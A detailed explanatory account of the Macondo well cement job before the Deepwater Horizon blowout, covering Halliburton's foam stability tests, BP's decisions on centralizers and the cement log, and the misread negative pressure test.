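A reading of 15.9 ppg gives 0.050 gallons of gas, about a third of the intended amount. A reading of 15.0 ppg gives 0.113 gallons, or about three quarters. The calculation ignores the weight of the gas and assumes that the base slurry weighed 16.7 ppg in every test, although the recipe changed slightly. Both readings from 13 February are higher than this assumed weight for slurry without gas, which suggests that the foam had collapsed and solids had sunk towards the bottom.

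The calculation also applies only at atmospheric pressure. The National Academy of Engineering and National Research Council calculated that a 14.5 ppg foam is about 13 percent gas by volume in a laboratory but needs 17.4 percent at the bottom of the well, where pressure makes the nitrogen much denser. At the mixer on the rig, about two thirds of the foam would have been gas.

In the February tests, the base slurry was also very thin, which can be a sign that it will separate. It set extremely slowly, which suggested too much retarder, the chemical that delays setting.

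The 18 April result is harder to judge because Halliburton's documents do not show whether the foam weighed 14.5 or 15.0 ppg when it was made. If the laboratory made a 14.5 ppg foam that lost some gas as it set, the foam might count as stable, since half a pound per gallon is not clearly a "large" change. If the foam weighed 15.0 ppg from the start, the API recommends redesigning the slurry, because a crew would struggle to reach the right density in the field.

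It is also unclear which recipe the laboratory tested that day. The investigators put the retarder at 0.08 gallons per sack of cement in the text of their report, but at 0.09, the dose that went into the well, in their table of results. Halliburton (2010) supports the lower figure. In a statement of 28 October, the company said that it had tested the foam at 0.08 gallons per sack, that BP had then asked for 0.09, and that it had not tested the stability of the foam at the higher dose. If that is right, nobody had tested the stability of the foam that Halliburton pumped. But in a statement of 11 January, Halliburton (2011) described the same test as one on the cement used in the well.

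The extra retarder may have made little difference. Oilfield Testing & Consulting tested the unfoamed slurry twice at each dose, letting it stand in cylinders tilted at 45 degrees. Solids settled in all four tests. Free fluid made up 3.4 and 7.4 percent of the volume at the lower dose, and 4.8 and 5.2 percent at the higher dose.

### What reached BP

Halliburton sent BP none of the February data until 8 March, when Gagliano emailed his plan for cementing one of the casing strings and attached the laboratory's official report. The report included the 17 February result but not the worse one from four days earlier, and it wrongly stated that the laboratory had not conditioned the cement. Gagliano did not draw attention to the failure. The kick happened the same day, so BP's engineers may have had little time for an attachment about cement they would not need for weeks.

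Halliburton's laboratory reports had no summary, no overall assessment of the slurry and no reference values for a good result. They gave densities as specific gravity (the ratio to the density of water) instead of in pounds per gallon. The target specific gravity was about 1.74, and the sample measured about 1.9 at both top and bottom, so anyone checking only for a difference between the two would have found none. The National Commission's investigators suggested that Halliburton could have printed its pass criteria next to the data, which might have helped its own staff as well as BP's.

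On 1 April Morel asked Halliburton to start testing cement for the production casing. He called it an important job and wrote that "we need to have the data well in advance". Gagliano answered the same day that he had already run the pilot tests and would do more once he had samples from the rig and the latest well temperatures. He also sent BP the February report, which included the failed result, for the second time.

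Gagliano seems to have ordered the new tests only on 12 April. The laboratory used dry blend, additives and water from the rig, and by about 15 April another test had failed. On 17 April Gagliano emailed Morel, Cocales and Walz two reports, one for each dose of retarder. The reports included the thickening time (how long a slurry stays liquid enough to pump) but no foam stability results, and he did not mention the failure in his email.

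BP wanted the cement to stay liquid longer because it planned to pump it slowly to protect the rock. Morel replied that he would prefer the extra pumping time "with the added risk of having issues with the nitrogen", and asked for Gagliano's thoughts. (BOEMRE says this email was sent to Guide.) Morel evidently understood that more retarder could harm the foam. A stability test on the new recipe was the obvious way to check, but BP does not appear to have insisted on seeing the results of one before the job.

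BP also went ahead without waiting for the results of a compressive strength test, which shows how long the cement takes to become strong enough. BOEMRE found that Gagliano told Morel and the well site leaders on 19 April that this test was unfinished. Halliburton said in its October statement that it had shared strength results for the nine-gallon recipe with BP before the job began. Both accounts could be true if the results arrived later on 19 April, but BOEMRE concluded that Halliburton never finished the final analysis.

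BP received the 18 April stability result on 26 April, six days after the blowout. BOEMRE found no evidence that BP or Halliburton showed any of the stability results to Transocean, whose crew relied on the cement.

### Halliburton's defence

Halliburton argued that the February tests were only pilots. The laboratory had run them before anyone knew the final conditions in the well, on a recipe with about twice as much retarder as the final one. The argument has some merit, because extra retarder can thin a slurry and make its foam less stable. The National Commission's investigators accepted that people could debate how well any one test predicted how the final cement would behave. But they thought Halliburton should still have acted in February, when its design at the time failed under the conditions it expected. They found no sign that its staff had seriously considered a new design. Gagliano's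 reply of 1 April also weakens Halliburton's argument, because he offered the February report when BP asked for tests of this cement.

In a January statement, Halliburton dismissed the 13 April test as irrelevant, saying a technician had weighed the cement sample wrongly. The investigators could not confirm this from the laboratory document that Halliburton cited. Their chief, Fred Bartlit, had earlier acknowledged that the laboratory might have run the test improperly, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Tests warned of cement problems before well's blowout*.

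Halliburton also claimed that BP had known about the problems with this test. Morel had told Hafle that an earlier test had issues, but the investigators took him to mean a strength test. BP may therefore have heard that something had gone wrong without learning that the foam had failed.

By 15 April the cement had failed every stability test, so even if the technician made a mistake, Halliburton had no good result to rely on. The job was only days away, and the investigators thought that Halliburton should have told BP immediately and started changing the recipe. Instead the laboratory repeated the test and conditioned the slurry for twice as long. A weighing error would justify repeating the test but not conditioning the slurry for longer, which the investigators' experts thought made a pass more likely.

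Halliburton's account of the last test changed over time. In the Oil & Gas Journal article *Halliburton officials defend Macondo well's cement job*, Halliburton official Roth described curing the sample for 48 hours and finding "good stability". Handwritten laboratory notes show that the test started at 2:15 a.m. on 18 April, so a 48-hour test would have ended at 2:15 a.m. on 20 April, after the crew had finished pumping the cement at 12:35 a.m.

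Halliburton later said that the test had taken 38 hours and that its computer system notified Gagliano at 4:14 p.m. on 19 April, more than three hours before pumping began, that the laboratory had finished and the foam had passed. The shorter time is plausible. Halliburton pointed out that industry standards let a laboratory end the test after 24 hours or once the sample has set. But 38 hours is just the time between the start recorded in the notes and the notification, so the figure is not independent evidence.

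The investigators said they could neither accept nor reject this account without testimony, which Halliburton declined to provide. A computer notification does not show that an engineer looked at the densities. Halliburton did not say that any engineer had done so before the job, and it would not identify its standard for a pass or the person who applied it. If Gagliano did learn that afternoon that the foam had passed, there is no sign that he told BP before the job, even though BP had been pressing him for results.

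Richard Vargo, a Halliburton cementing expert, testified in November 2010, "I don't think at this point I would choose to run this slurry." The investigators could not tell why his colleagues had run it. The people responsible may not have known about the test results, understood their importance, or been worried enough by them. Halliburton produced no evidence that a supervisor or senior specialist had reviewed the final recipe. A review would have given the company a second chance to notice the results before the cement left the rig.

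### BP's supervision of Halliburton

BP had reason to be careful with Halliburton's laboratory reports. In 2007 it had hired Cemtech Consulting to review Halliburton's foamed cement job at Na Kika, another BP project in the Gulf. Halliburton's first recipe there had also tended to separate and had needed a redesign. Cemtech thought the laboratory's staff were very good at running tests but had little experience evaluating the data or helping engineers improve a cementing plan. It called the reports "difficult to evaluate" and "often incomplete", and complained that they came without supporting charts and data. The National Commission's investigators found no sign that BP had pressed Halliburton, or BP's own engineers in the Gulf, to fix these problems.

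BP also had a more recent warning from Macondo itself, when the crew drilled through the cement at the bottom of the 16-inch casing and BP found signs that it had not set properly. A BP engineer told the investigators that Halliburton had blamed contamination, and that cementing contractors typically did. BP did not then question the cement recipe for the production casing, although it had questioned Gagliano's recipes on other occasions.

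By April BP's engineers had lost patience with Gagliano. Morel complained to Hafle that he had asked for tests several times and that Gagliano had "waited until the last minute as he has done throughout this well", leaving too little time to adjust the slurry. Hafle agreed that BP should ask for a replacement soon. BP had apparently already asked for one, and Halliburton seems to have agreed. Walz wrote on 18 April that he and Guide would be meeting Halliburton. On the day of the blowout, the engineers were still emailing about how to handle Gagliano's performance in the meantime, but nobody was checking his work more closely.

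They seem to have been frustrated largely because the strength and thickening results came late. BP had also asked Gagliano for the foam stability results, but it let the job go ahead without waiting for them. When the investigators asked why BP had not insisted on them, a BP representative answered, "I think we didn't appreciate the importance of the foam stability tests."

Cunningham would have understood their importance. Morel consulted him on 13 April about Halliburton's computer modelling of the job, around the day the laboratory began the test that failed, but the team did not ask him to review the foamed recipe. When he saw it after the accident, he immediately raised several concerns. He was surprised that it contained a defoamer and lacked an additive to stop the slurry losing water into the rock. Hindsight makes faults easier to see, but both points were visible in the list of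 ingredients, and he had already warned Morel about foam in March.

Halliburton had more of the data, was better placed to interpret it, and chose what to send to BP. It twice left out a bad result. BP could have read the failed result it did have, though not the one from 13 April, and could have refused to pump the cement until it saw another test result. In a letter quoted by WBUR (2010), Bartlit divided the blame similarly, writing that Halliburton "(and perhaps BP)" should have considered redesigning the slurry.

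### Chevron's tests

After the blowout, BP paid an independent laboratory, CSI, to test a similar cement. Halliburton would not supply its additives, so CSI used substitutes. CSI's foam was unstable under several conditions. According to the Oil & Gas Journal, Roth objected to the substitutes and to the kind of blender CSI used.

The National Commission then asked Chevron to run new tests in its Houston laboratory. This time Halliburton provided cement and additives of the kinds used at Macondo, though from stock rather than from the rig. Craig Gardner, who led Chevron's cementing team, reported the results in October 2010 (Gardner (2010), *Cement Testing Results*). Halliburton had declined to explain its test methods fully, so his team tried several.

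The first three tests used slurry that had not been conditioned before foaming. Solids settled in the first two, and the density of the set cement from the third ranged from 11.7 pounds per gallon (ppg) at the top to 14.1 ppg at the bottom. The fourth test used slurry conditioned for 20 minutes, but the foam was still too light. The fifth followed an API procedure for correcting the density, in which the target was set at 14.9 ppg so that the foam would come out at 14.5 ppg. The foam came out at 14.9 ppg, and the API recommends redesigning the base slurry when that happens.

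Gardner's team conditioned the slurry for three hours in the remaining four tests, to match the time in Halliburton's report. In three of them, foam that began at about 14.7 ppg weighed between 15.0 and 16.5 after standing for two hours, and the set samples were also uneven. The other test used a fresh cement sample from the manufacturer instead of Halliburton's, and the set cement ranged from about 14 ppg at the top to almost 20 at the very bottom. The team also tried to make two-inch cubes of foamed cement for a crushing test, but did not crush them because they lost about a quarter of their height as they cured.

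Halliburton objected that Chevron had tested stock materials rather than the actual blend from the rig, which a court order prevented Halliburton from handing over. The investigators answered that the two had the same composition. Many of Chevron's other measurements agreed reasonably well with Halliburton's, including the 16.7 ppg density of the base slurry, so the materials are less likely to explain the difference in foam results. Neither company's tests could reproduce the pressure at the bottom of the well, but none of Chevron's nine tests, with or without conditioning, produced a stable foam.

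## Risks of the cement job that the rig crew was not told about

Unstable foam was one reason to doubt the cement at the bottom of the Macondo well. By the time pumping began on the evening of 19 April, BP's engineers in Houston knew of at least six others, most of which they had deliberately accepted. The people who tested the cement the next day and watched the well afterwards never got the full list.

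### Six known risks

After the mud losses of early April, BP's engineers treated further losses into the rock as the cement job's biggest risk. To limit pressure on the rock, they chose to use less cement, pump it more slowly and circulate less mud beforehand. The National Commission's investigators thought the engineers might well have been right about the biggest risk, but found that the engineers had not considered how these precautions together made a poor seal more likely. The investigators' figures show how far the job departed from plans, guidance or predictions.

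| Risk | Plan, guidance or prediction | What BP did or saw | Why it mattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low cement volume | 1,000 feet of cement above the highest permeable zone, unless a log would check it | 503 feet planned; about 60 barrels in all, including the nitrogen | A small batch leaves little margin for contamination or misplacement |
| Low pumping rate | Faster in earlier plans | 4 barrels a minute or less | Slow cement clears less mud from the annulus |
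| Little circulation beforehand | 2,760 barrels, to bring mud from the bottom up to the rig | About 350 barrels | Debris and thickened mud can stay in the cement's way |
| Trouble closing the float valves | About 6 barrels a minute to close them | Never a steady rate above 4.3 | Cement can flow back into the casing through open valves |
| Low pressure afterwards | 570 psi at 4 barrels a minute | 340 psi, then 396 psi with another pump | Something in the casing or valves might have broken |
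| Few centralizers | 21 in Halliburton's most favourable model | 6 | Off-centre casing can leave channels of mud in the cement |

The float valves sit in a collar near the bottom of the casing and stop cement from flowing back in. A tube holds them open while the crew lowers the casing. The crew then pushes the tube out by pumping mud through two small holes in it, fast enough to create a pressure difference of 500 to 700 psi. On the afternoon of 19 April, the mud would not flow. The crew made nine attempts, and something gave way at 3,142 psi.

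Morel, who was on the rig, told Weatherford, the supplier, that he was "still not sure what we blew yet". Weatherford had warned him that 1,300 psi could force a ball out of the tube and leave the valves open. Guide later testified that he and Morel had not discussed this possibility.

The pressure needed to keep the mud moving was then much lower than M-I SWACO had calculated. Kaluza and Morel consulted Guide, and the crew switched pumps and checked another valve for leaks. They eventually blamed a faulty gauge, though the investigators found no evidence that anyone had confirmed the fault. BP has since said that M-I SWACO's prediction was wrong and the reading was normal, but nobody on the rig knew that at the time.

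The people on the rig knew about some of the risks of the cement job. Kaluza and the drill crew had struggled with the float valves, and one of the well site leaders had given Halliburton the reduced circulation volumes. But the investigators found nobody at BP, in Houston or offshore, who had identified all the risks. BP's onshore team did not stress the risks to the well site leaders who would oversee the pressure test, or to the Transocean crew and Sperry Drilling mudloggers who would watch for kicks. Transocean did not know that Halliburton had recommended more centralizers.

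A Shell representative told the investigators that, given these risks, his company would not have counted the annulus cement as a barrier even after a successful negative pressure test. Hearing such an assessment would have given the crew more reason to distrust an odd reading.

### The centralizer dispute

A centralizer fits around the casing and holds it in the middle of the hole. Cement takes the easiest path, so if the casing lies to one side, the cement may fill the wide side of the annulus and leave a channel of mud in the narrow side. Oil and gas can get past the cement through this channel.

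BP's September 2009 well plan called for at least 16 centralizers and its January 2010 plan for at least 11, though both assumed a deeper well and wider casing. On 31 March Morel asked Weatherford for seven to ten. Weatherford had six in stock and needed up to ten days to make more. BP settled for six, although there was still time to order more.

On 14 April Gagliano modelled the cement job with Halliburton's OptiCem software. He had no measurements of the finished hole yet, so he assumed a regular shape and well-centred casing, and the model showed no significant channelling. BP relied on this result when it chose to run a continuous string of casing from the seafloor to the bottom of the well, instead of a shorter liner that would have been easier to cement.

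The next day Gagliano had the measurements, and the model now showed channelling with ten centralizers. Guide was out of the office, so Walz got permission from Sims to fly out 15 more, the most that one helicopter could carry. With the six already on the rig, that made 21, and Gagliano ran the model again with that number. Halliburton later said it had recommended 21, a number that partly reflected how many BP could get to the rig in time.

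This run gave a better result. BP's *Deepwater Horizon Accident Investigation Report* (2010) states that the channelling disappeared, while the National Commission's investigators describe it only as reduced. A congressional committee later filed the run's output, Halliburton's *Production Casing Design Report* (2010), under the word "minor".

When the extra centralizers arrived on 16 April, Morel saw that they were designed to slide over the casing and needed separate collars to hold them in place. The collars were coming by boat, and Morel told Guide they would arrive in time. According to the National Commission's *The Macondo Well and the Blowout*, Guide still objected, telling Walz that fitting the centralizers would take ten hours and add 45 pieces of equipment that could come off on the way down. Another BP well in the Gulf had recently had trouble with similar parts. Walz agreed to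 go back to six centralizers and apologised for the mistake.

Guide's concern was legitimate, since casing that sticks partway down a well is a serious problem. BP had flown out a Weatherford technician, Daniel Oldfather, who had installed centralizers on ten jobs without any of them catching, but nobody asked for his opinion. BP also didn't ask Gagliano to model the job with six centralizers. Cocales wrote to Morel, "who cares, it's done, end of story", and added that they would probably get a good cement job.

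Cocales also wrote that he would rather have to repair the cement than get the casing stuck. He meant repairing it with a squeeze, in which the crew makes holes in the casing and forces more cement through them. The investigators found no sign that anyone at BP or Halliburton had considered that poor centring might make a blowout more likely.

### Halliburton's report of 18 April

BP did not tell Halliburton that it had gone back to six centralizers. Gagliano heard it from a Halliburton cementer on the rig. He emailed BP to ask whether it was true and whether he should run the model again, but nobody replied. He ran it anyway on the morning of 18 April, when the crew was already lowering the casing, and sent the results at about 9 p.m. The model predicted channelling and a "SEVERE" potential for gas to flow into the cement.

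These warnings were hard to find in Halliburton's *9 7/8" X 7" Production Casing Design Report* (2010). The cover carries a notice that anyone who applies the report does so at their own risk. The report has no summary, and its first dozen or so pages are mostly tables of well angles, fluid properties and pumping schedules. The gas flow result is on page 18, and the channelling appears only as unexplained jagged areas in a diagram on page 23. The National Commission's investigators concluded that BP's engineers had at most skimmed the predictions.

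The poor format does not fully excuse BP. Gagliano spoke to Walz about channelling on the morning of 19 April. Before the crew pumped any cement, Walz raised it with Guide, who had rejected the extra centralizers.

BP later pointed to errors in the model. Gagliano had entered seven evenly spaced centralizers, but BP used six, in positions Morel chose. Gagliano had also entered a reservoir pressure equivalent to 13.97 ppg mud, when measurements in the well showed 12.6. At a vertical depth of 18,189 feet, the difference is about 1,300 psi (0.052 × (13.97 − 12.6) × 18,189), enough to make gas flow look considerably more likely than it was. But the pressure error did not affect the channelling prediction, and using one fewer centralizer would have made the centring worse. BP's own investigators called the 18 April run the most accurate prediction of channelling. BP had disregarded that run, whose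 result was unwelcome, after trusting the less accurate 14 April run, which assumed an ideal hole.

Nobody has examined the cement in place, so nobody knows whether channels formed in it. Halliburton blamed the cement's failure on the shortage of centralizers, while BP said the shortage probably had not contributed. The National Commission's investigators accepted neither claim.

### Full returns and the cancelled cement log

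On 15 April Hafle drew up a decision tree for checking the cement. The first question was whether the well had lost fluid during the job. If as much mud came back to the rig as the crew pumped in, which drillers call full returns, BP would not run a cement evaluation log.

The crew got full returns, which showed that the cement had not leaked into the rock, the danger BP's engineers had worried about for ten days. But the crew could not tell from the returns where the cement had gone, whether mud had contaminated it or left channels in it, or whether the foam was stable.

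BP's team also relied on lift pressure, the rise in pump pressure as heavy cement flows out of the bottom of the casing and up the annulus. At Macondo the rise was about 100 psi at most, which one expert called "nearly unreadable", because the foamed cement was barely heavier than the mud. A thousand feet of 14.5 ppg cement exerts only about 17 psi more than the same height of 14.17 ppg mud.

The small difference in weight also made the check on the float valves unreliable. Two men watched for cement flowing back and saw about as much fluid as they expected. But in Halliburton's model, the pressure pushing the cement back was only 38 psi, so even open valves might have produced too little flow to notice.

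Halliburton's engineer on the rig, Nathaniel Chaisson, reported at 5:45 a.m. on 20 April that the job had gone well. He later explained that it had been successful "on the surface" and that he could not be sure the cement had sealed the well. Morel noted that one of the plugs separating the cement from the mud had landed nine barrels early, a possible sign of contamination, but he too emailed colleagues that the job had gone well.

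A Schlumberger team was already on the rig to run the log, at a cost of about $128,000. BP discussed the cement with its contractors in a call at 7:30 that morning and decided it did not need the team, which left by helicopter at about 11:15. Cancelling the log probably saved eight hours, worth about $330,000 at BP's daily costs. A BP engineer responsible for the next phase of the well was surprised by the decision and wrote to Morel that he had thought the team was planning to run a log.

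The National Commission's investigators thought BP should have run a log to evaluate the cement, because the job was unusually delicate and the crew would soon depend on it as the only barrier inside the well. They said most operators would not have run one at this stage. BP's own rules required a "proven cement evaluation technique" when there was less than 1,000 feet of cement above a permeable zone. BP argued that the rules did not say when to use it, but conceded that the team should have made a formal risk assessment. The law firm Morrow & Sheppard's *Deepwater Horizon Retrospective, Part II* quotes the trial judge's 2014 finding that skipping the log was "a substantial cause of the blowout".

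However, the logging tool could not have reached most of the cement beside the main reservoir or any of the cement inside the foot of the casing. Schlumberger planned to log upwards from the float collar, which was at about 18,116 feet by Halliburton's figures, and the reservoir began at 18,100 feet. The log could still have revealed channels in the several hundred feet above, which might have been enough to make BP stop.

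### Why the contractors did not press BP

Before the job, Halliburton's Gagliano mentioned the risk of channelling, and his colleague Chaisson suggested a full circulation of mud, but a well site leader told Chaisson that BP would pump less. Halliburton's staff did not object to the low cement volume or pumping rate. Gagliano later said he would have recommended a cement log because there were so few centralizers, but that Halliburton did not recommend logs and he "was never asked". He also said he had not expected a well control problem, so he may have kept quiet partly because he underestimated the danger.

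Weatherford was just as deferential. Oldfather only learned that BP would not use the centralizers when he asked, hours after he should have started fitting them. He was concerned and called his supervisor, who told him, "Third party, we do what the company man requests."

Halliburton maintained that judging the risk was BP's job. Hart Energy's *Halliburton Heads Capitol Hill* reports that in 2010 Halliburton said the well owner had to order any cement log and decide on repairs. At the 2013 trial, according to Oil & Gas IQ's *Gavels in the Gulf the BP Trial Week 6 in Review*, Halliburton described BP's choices as operational decisions and said a squeeze could have repaired the cement if a test had shown it to be faulty.

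The National Commission's investigators replied that if the operator makes all the decisions, the contractor has to give it all the information it needs to make them. Halliburton had not done so with its foam tests. Halliburton's position is stronger on volume, pumping rate and circulation, because BP had chosen these itself. BP lacked an independent opinion on whether the job as a whole was likely to succeed with those choices. Halliburton advertised its cementing expertise and was the obvious company to provide one, but BP did not ask.

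### Late changes inside BP

On 12 April, Murry Sepulvado, a BP well site leader, asked Morel for the procedures for the casing, the cement and the temporary abandonment. "We are in the dark," he wrote. Morel sent a draft that day, and BP changed the abandonment procedure repeatedly over the next eight days.

| Date | Main steps in the abandonment procedure |
|---|---|
| 12 April | Lock the casing to the wellhead, then set a cement plug 933 feet below the seafloor; no negative pressure test |
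| 14 April | Set the plug first, 3,300 feet below the seafloor and in mud; test afterwards, which would check the plug instead of the cement at the bottom |
| 15 April | Test the cement at the bottom first, then displace the mud and set the plug in seawater |
| 20 April | Displace the mud down to 8,367 feet, test, displace the rest, then set the plug |

Many of the changes followed from the lockdown sleeve, the fitting that locks the casing to the wellhead. BP wanted the Deepwater Horizon to install the sleeve, which would save more than $2 million, and to install it last so that other work would not damage it. Setting the sleeve took 100,000 pounds of force, and the team planned to supply it by hanging about 3,000 feet of drill pipe beneath the sleeve. The plug had to go deeper to leave room for the pipe. The team also wanted the plug to set in seawater, so the crew had to replace the mud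 with seawater first. The cement at the bottom would therefore be the only physical barrier in the well during this displacement.

BP argued that this procedure was necessary. The National Commission's investigators disagreed, noting that BP had set sleeves on other wells using heavier pipe, which takes up much less room. The rig had such pipe aboard by 17 April.

The investigators found no formal risk assessment of any version of the procedure. BP's process for reviewing changes covered the well plan but not procedures like this one. When Morel asked his colleagues on 15 April whether anyone objected to setting a deep plug in seawater, Hafle answered, "Seems ok to me." On 17 April, Guide told Sims that the well site leaders had come to their "wits end" over last-minute changes.

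The crew first saw the final version of the plan at a meeting at 11 a.m. on 20 April. Hafle, BP's senior drilling engineer, had just returned from vacation. That afternoon he called Kaluza, BP's representative on the rig, because the plan differed from the procedure the federal regulator had approved. Neither man knew why, and Kaluza had to wake Morel to find out.

Kaluza had come from a rig in BP's Thunder Horse field and did not know Macondo's history. BP's guidelines required a formal review, with approval from several managers, when someone with specific knowledge left a project, but BP did not carry one out when Kaluza replaced Ronnie Sepulvado. Sepulvado had ordered the cement logging team and reminded Morel to include a negative pressure test. BP could have asked the regulator to let Sepulvado postpone his training course, but did not. Vidrine, the other well site leader, had been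 on the rig for only a few months.

### The disputed hydrocarbon zone

Halliburton later accused BP of withholding a basic fact about the well. Federal rules required the cement to reach at least 500 feet above the highest zone containing oil or gas. BP put that zone at 17,803 feet and therefore planned for the cement to reach 17,300 feet.

On 1 September 2011 Halliburton sued BP in a Texas state court for negligent misrepresentation, business disparagement and defamation, and asked to add a fraud claim to the federal litigation in New Orleans. In a statement the next day, Halliburton (2011) said BP had given it inaccurate information about where the hydrocarbon zones were. The complaint, quoted by Courthouse News, alleged that BP knew or should have known of a higher zone and left it out of its accident report for profit. According to gCaptain's article *Halliburton*, BP called the suit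 an attempt to "divert attention" from Halliburton's own role and said it needed to review the claims before responding to their substance.

The dispute came up again at the 2013 trial in New Orleans, where an expert witness for Halliburton testified that there was a gas-bearing sand about 300 feet above BP's highest zone. Oil & Gas IQ's *Gavels in the Gulf the BP Trial Week 5 in Review* reports that documents showed BP had known about it. Testimony quoted in *Possibility of practical thinking overcoming systemic management failures* (2014) identifies the sand as zone M57B, at 17,467 feet.

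The planned cement reached only 167 feet above M57B. If M57B counted as a hydrocarbon zone, the rule required cement up to a depth of 16,967 feet, about 200 feet inside the previous casing. BP's policy discouraged sealing the annulus this way because trapped fluid can build up pressure as it warms. A taller column would also have put more pressure on the weak rock below. So BP had practical reasons to prefer a lower top zone, but that does not prove that anyone hid the higher one.

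The evidence for the zone came from a witness for one side, but BP's documents support his account of what BP knew, if Oil & Gas IQ described them correctly. It is unclear how the Texas suit ended.

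## The negative pressure test and the two hours after it

After BP sent the logging team ashore on 20 April, the negative pressure test was the crew's only remaining way to check the cement at the bottom of the Macondo well. They began the test just before 5 p.m., and over the next three hours the gauges showed several times that the well was leaking. BP's well site leaders and Transocean's drill crew discussed the readings at length, decided that the well was sealed, and began removing more of the mud that held back the oil and gas.

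### What the test could show

The well had already passed two other pressure tests that day. In the early morning the crew checked the seal between the production casing and the wellhead. Before noon they ran a positive pressure test, pumping fluid into the closed well and holding the pressure at 2,700 psi for 30 minutes. The National Commission's investigators explained that neither test put any load on the cement at the bottom, because a plug on top of the float collar shielded everything below it.

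In a negative pressure test, the crew lowers the pressure inside the well and watches whether anything comes in from outside. If fluid keeps flowing from an open line, or pressure builds up in a closed one, the well has a leak. The test at Macondo imitated the state in which the rig would leave the well, with seawater instead of mud down to 8,367 feet. It therefore lowered the pressure by about 2,350 psi (0.052 × (14.0 − 8.6) × 8,367), as much as the full displacement would.

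By a rough calculation, a full column of 14.0 ppg mud exerts about 13,240 psi at the bottom of the well, 18,189 feet down. The reservoir fluids, at the equivalent of 12.6 ppg, pushed back with about 11,920 psi. The mud exceeded that by about 1,300 psi, so taking away 2,350 psi left the well about 1,000 psi short, and oil and gas would enter if the cement leaked.

The crew could create these conditions without emptying the riser. They would pump seawater down the drill pipe until it pushed the mud in the upper well past the blowout preventer. Then they would close an annular preventer, a thick rubber ring in the blowout preventer that squeezes shut around the pipe. This would cut the well off from the heavy mud in the riser and leave only the seawater in the drill pipe pressing on it. Finally, they would open a valve at the top of the pipe to bleed off any leftover pressure, close it and watch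 the gauge. In a sound well, the gauge would stay at zero.

### A spacer made of leftovers

Seawater spoils drilling mud, so crews pump a buffer fluid called a spacer between the two. BP used about 454 barrels of spacer at Macondo, when 200 would normally have been enough. The spacer was two leftover batches of lost circulation material, a thick fluid that plugs cracks in rock. M-I SWACO had mixed them in April in case the well started losing mud again.

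BP would have had to ship the unused batches to shore and dispose of them as hazardous waste. BP and M-I SWACO reasoned that if the material had first gone through the well as a spacer, an exemption for drilling fluids would let them dump it in the sea. BP did not assess the risk of using the material this way. The National Commission's investigators found no operational reason for the choice and no evidence that anyone in the industry had used or tested such a spacer before.

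M-I SWACO warned BP that the material could "set up", or congeal, in "small restrictions" in the tools on the drill pipe. But it added that it did not expect any restriction tight enough to cause this, and that one batch lacked the ingredient that would make it harden. The warning concerned the drill pipe and did not mention the kill line, a pipe just over three inches wide that runs from the rig to the blowout preventer. Crews use the kill line to pump fluid into a closed well or let fluid out, and it turned out to be where a blockage would matter most. Notes of Kaluza's interview with BP's investigators suggest he did not realise the spacer could confuse the test results.

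The spacer was also heavy, at 16 ppg. Seawater at 8.6 ppg had to push it up the well and past the blowout preventer, and a heavy fluid tends to sink back through a lighter one.

Leo Lindner, the M-I SWACO drilling fluids specialist who wrote the displacement procedure, used the number of pump strokes to calculate how much to pump. He used the rig's customary figure of 0.126 barrels per stroke, which assumes the pumps deliver about 96 percent of their theoretical volume. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board later put the pumps' actual efficiency at 89 to 91 percent. The driller counted about 805 barrels of spacer and seawater, but at that efficiency the pumps would have delivered about 750.

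BP's investigators calculated that the spacer had cleared the preventer by 12 feet, assuming that none of it sank. Transocean calculated that about 100 barrels of spacer had stayed below the preventer.

### The readings from 4:53 to 7:55 p.m.

At about 3 p.m., Lindner led a safety meeting. Kaluza attended, then went to his office to work on the plan for the next cement plug, and seems to have missed the first part of the test.

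At 4:53 p.m. the crew closed the annular preventer, and the drill pipe gauge read 2,325 psi. Some pressure was normal at this point, because the mud and spacer outside the pipe weighed more than the seawater inside it. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board worked out how much the crew should have seen:

- mud in the riser: 0.052 × 14.2 × 3,746 = 2,766 psi
- spacer in the riser: 0.052 × 16 × 1,255 = 1,044 psi
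- seawater in the drill pipe over the same height: 0.052 × 8.55 × 5,001 = 2,223 psi

The first two minus the third gives about 1,590 psi, so the gauge read more than 700 psi too high. Spacer below the preventer would account for this. Each foot of spacer that replaces seawater adds 0.052 × (16 − 8.6), or about 0.38 psi. John Smith, an expert witness, estimated that the spacer reached at least 1,830 feet below the seafloor, which would add about 700 psi. But nobody seems to have calculated the expected pressure beforehand, so nobody saw that the reading was wrong. The crew could have reopened the preventer, pumped more seawater and started again.

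They then bled the drill pipe down to 1,250 psi to match the kill line and opened the valve between the kill line and the well. Both lines now led to the same closed space, so they should have shown the same pressure. Instead, the drill pipe rose to 1,400 psi and the kill line fell to 645 psi.

At 4:58 the crew tried to bleed the drill pipe to zero, but the pressure did not fall below 260 psi. When they closed the valve, the pressure rose to 1,262 psi. Three witnesses said 23 to 25 barrels had come out, though accounts of the volume differ. During the positive pressure test that morning, pumping in about 6.5 barrels had raised the pressure by 2,500 psi, so releasing around half as much pressure should have let out only a few barrels.

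At about 5:10 the crew noticed the fluid in the riser was dropping. People shone a flashlight down the opening in the rig floor to see how much had gone. Fluid was leaking past the annular preventer into the well. Jimmy Harrell, Transocean's most senior drilling manager on the rig, told the crew to close the preventer more tightly. Wyman Wheeler, the toolpusher on the day shift, topped up the riser with 20 to 25 barrels of mud, or as many as 60 by other accounts, and the level then held.

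Leaks past an annular preventer are common, and this one gave the crew a harmless explanation for the odd readings so far. The leak had probably also put more spacer beneath the preventer, but the crew did not flush it out. They do not seem to have agreed on what had happened. Chris Pleasant, a Transocean subsea supervisor, testified that Anderson, the night toolpusher, was convinced no mud had gone through the preventer, and that the group never clearly understood where the fluid went.

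At 5:26 the crew bled the drill pipe again, and this time the pressure fell to zero. Fifteen barrels came out, but a calculation would have predicted three to five. The crew closed the valve, and the pressure rose to 773 psi before they began bleeding it off again. The National Commission's investigators concluded that, with the blowout preventer sealed, only oil and gas leaking in from the reservoir could explain both the volume and the pressure.

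Shortly before 6 p.m. Kaluza had the crew bleed the well through the kill line instead, reportedly saying, "Let's open the kill line and see what happens." Witnesses' estimates of how much came out ranged from 3 to 15 barrels, and the line was still spurting water when the crew closed it. Over the next 30 to 40 minutes, the drill pipe pressure climbed to 1,400 psi. Later analysis found that this was roughly the pressure to expect if there were no cement at the bottom of the well.

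Vidrine, who was taking over from Kaluza, insisted on a new test on the kill line because BP's permit from the federal regulator specified that line. He also seems to have been unhappy with the first result. According to notes of his interview, he reasoned that 1,400 psi on the drill pipe should show up on the kill line as well. After 6:40 the crew made sure the kill line was full of seawater and bled its pressure to zero, releasing less than a barrel. They watched the line for 30 minutes from about 7:15 and saw no flow, while the drill pipe stayed at 1,400 psi.

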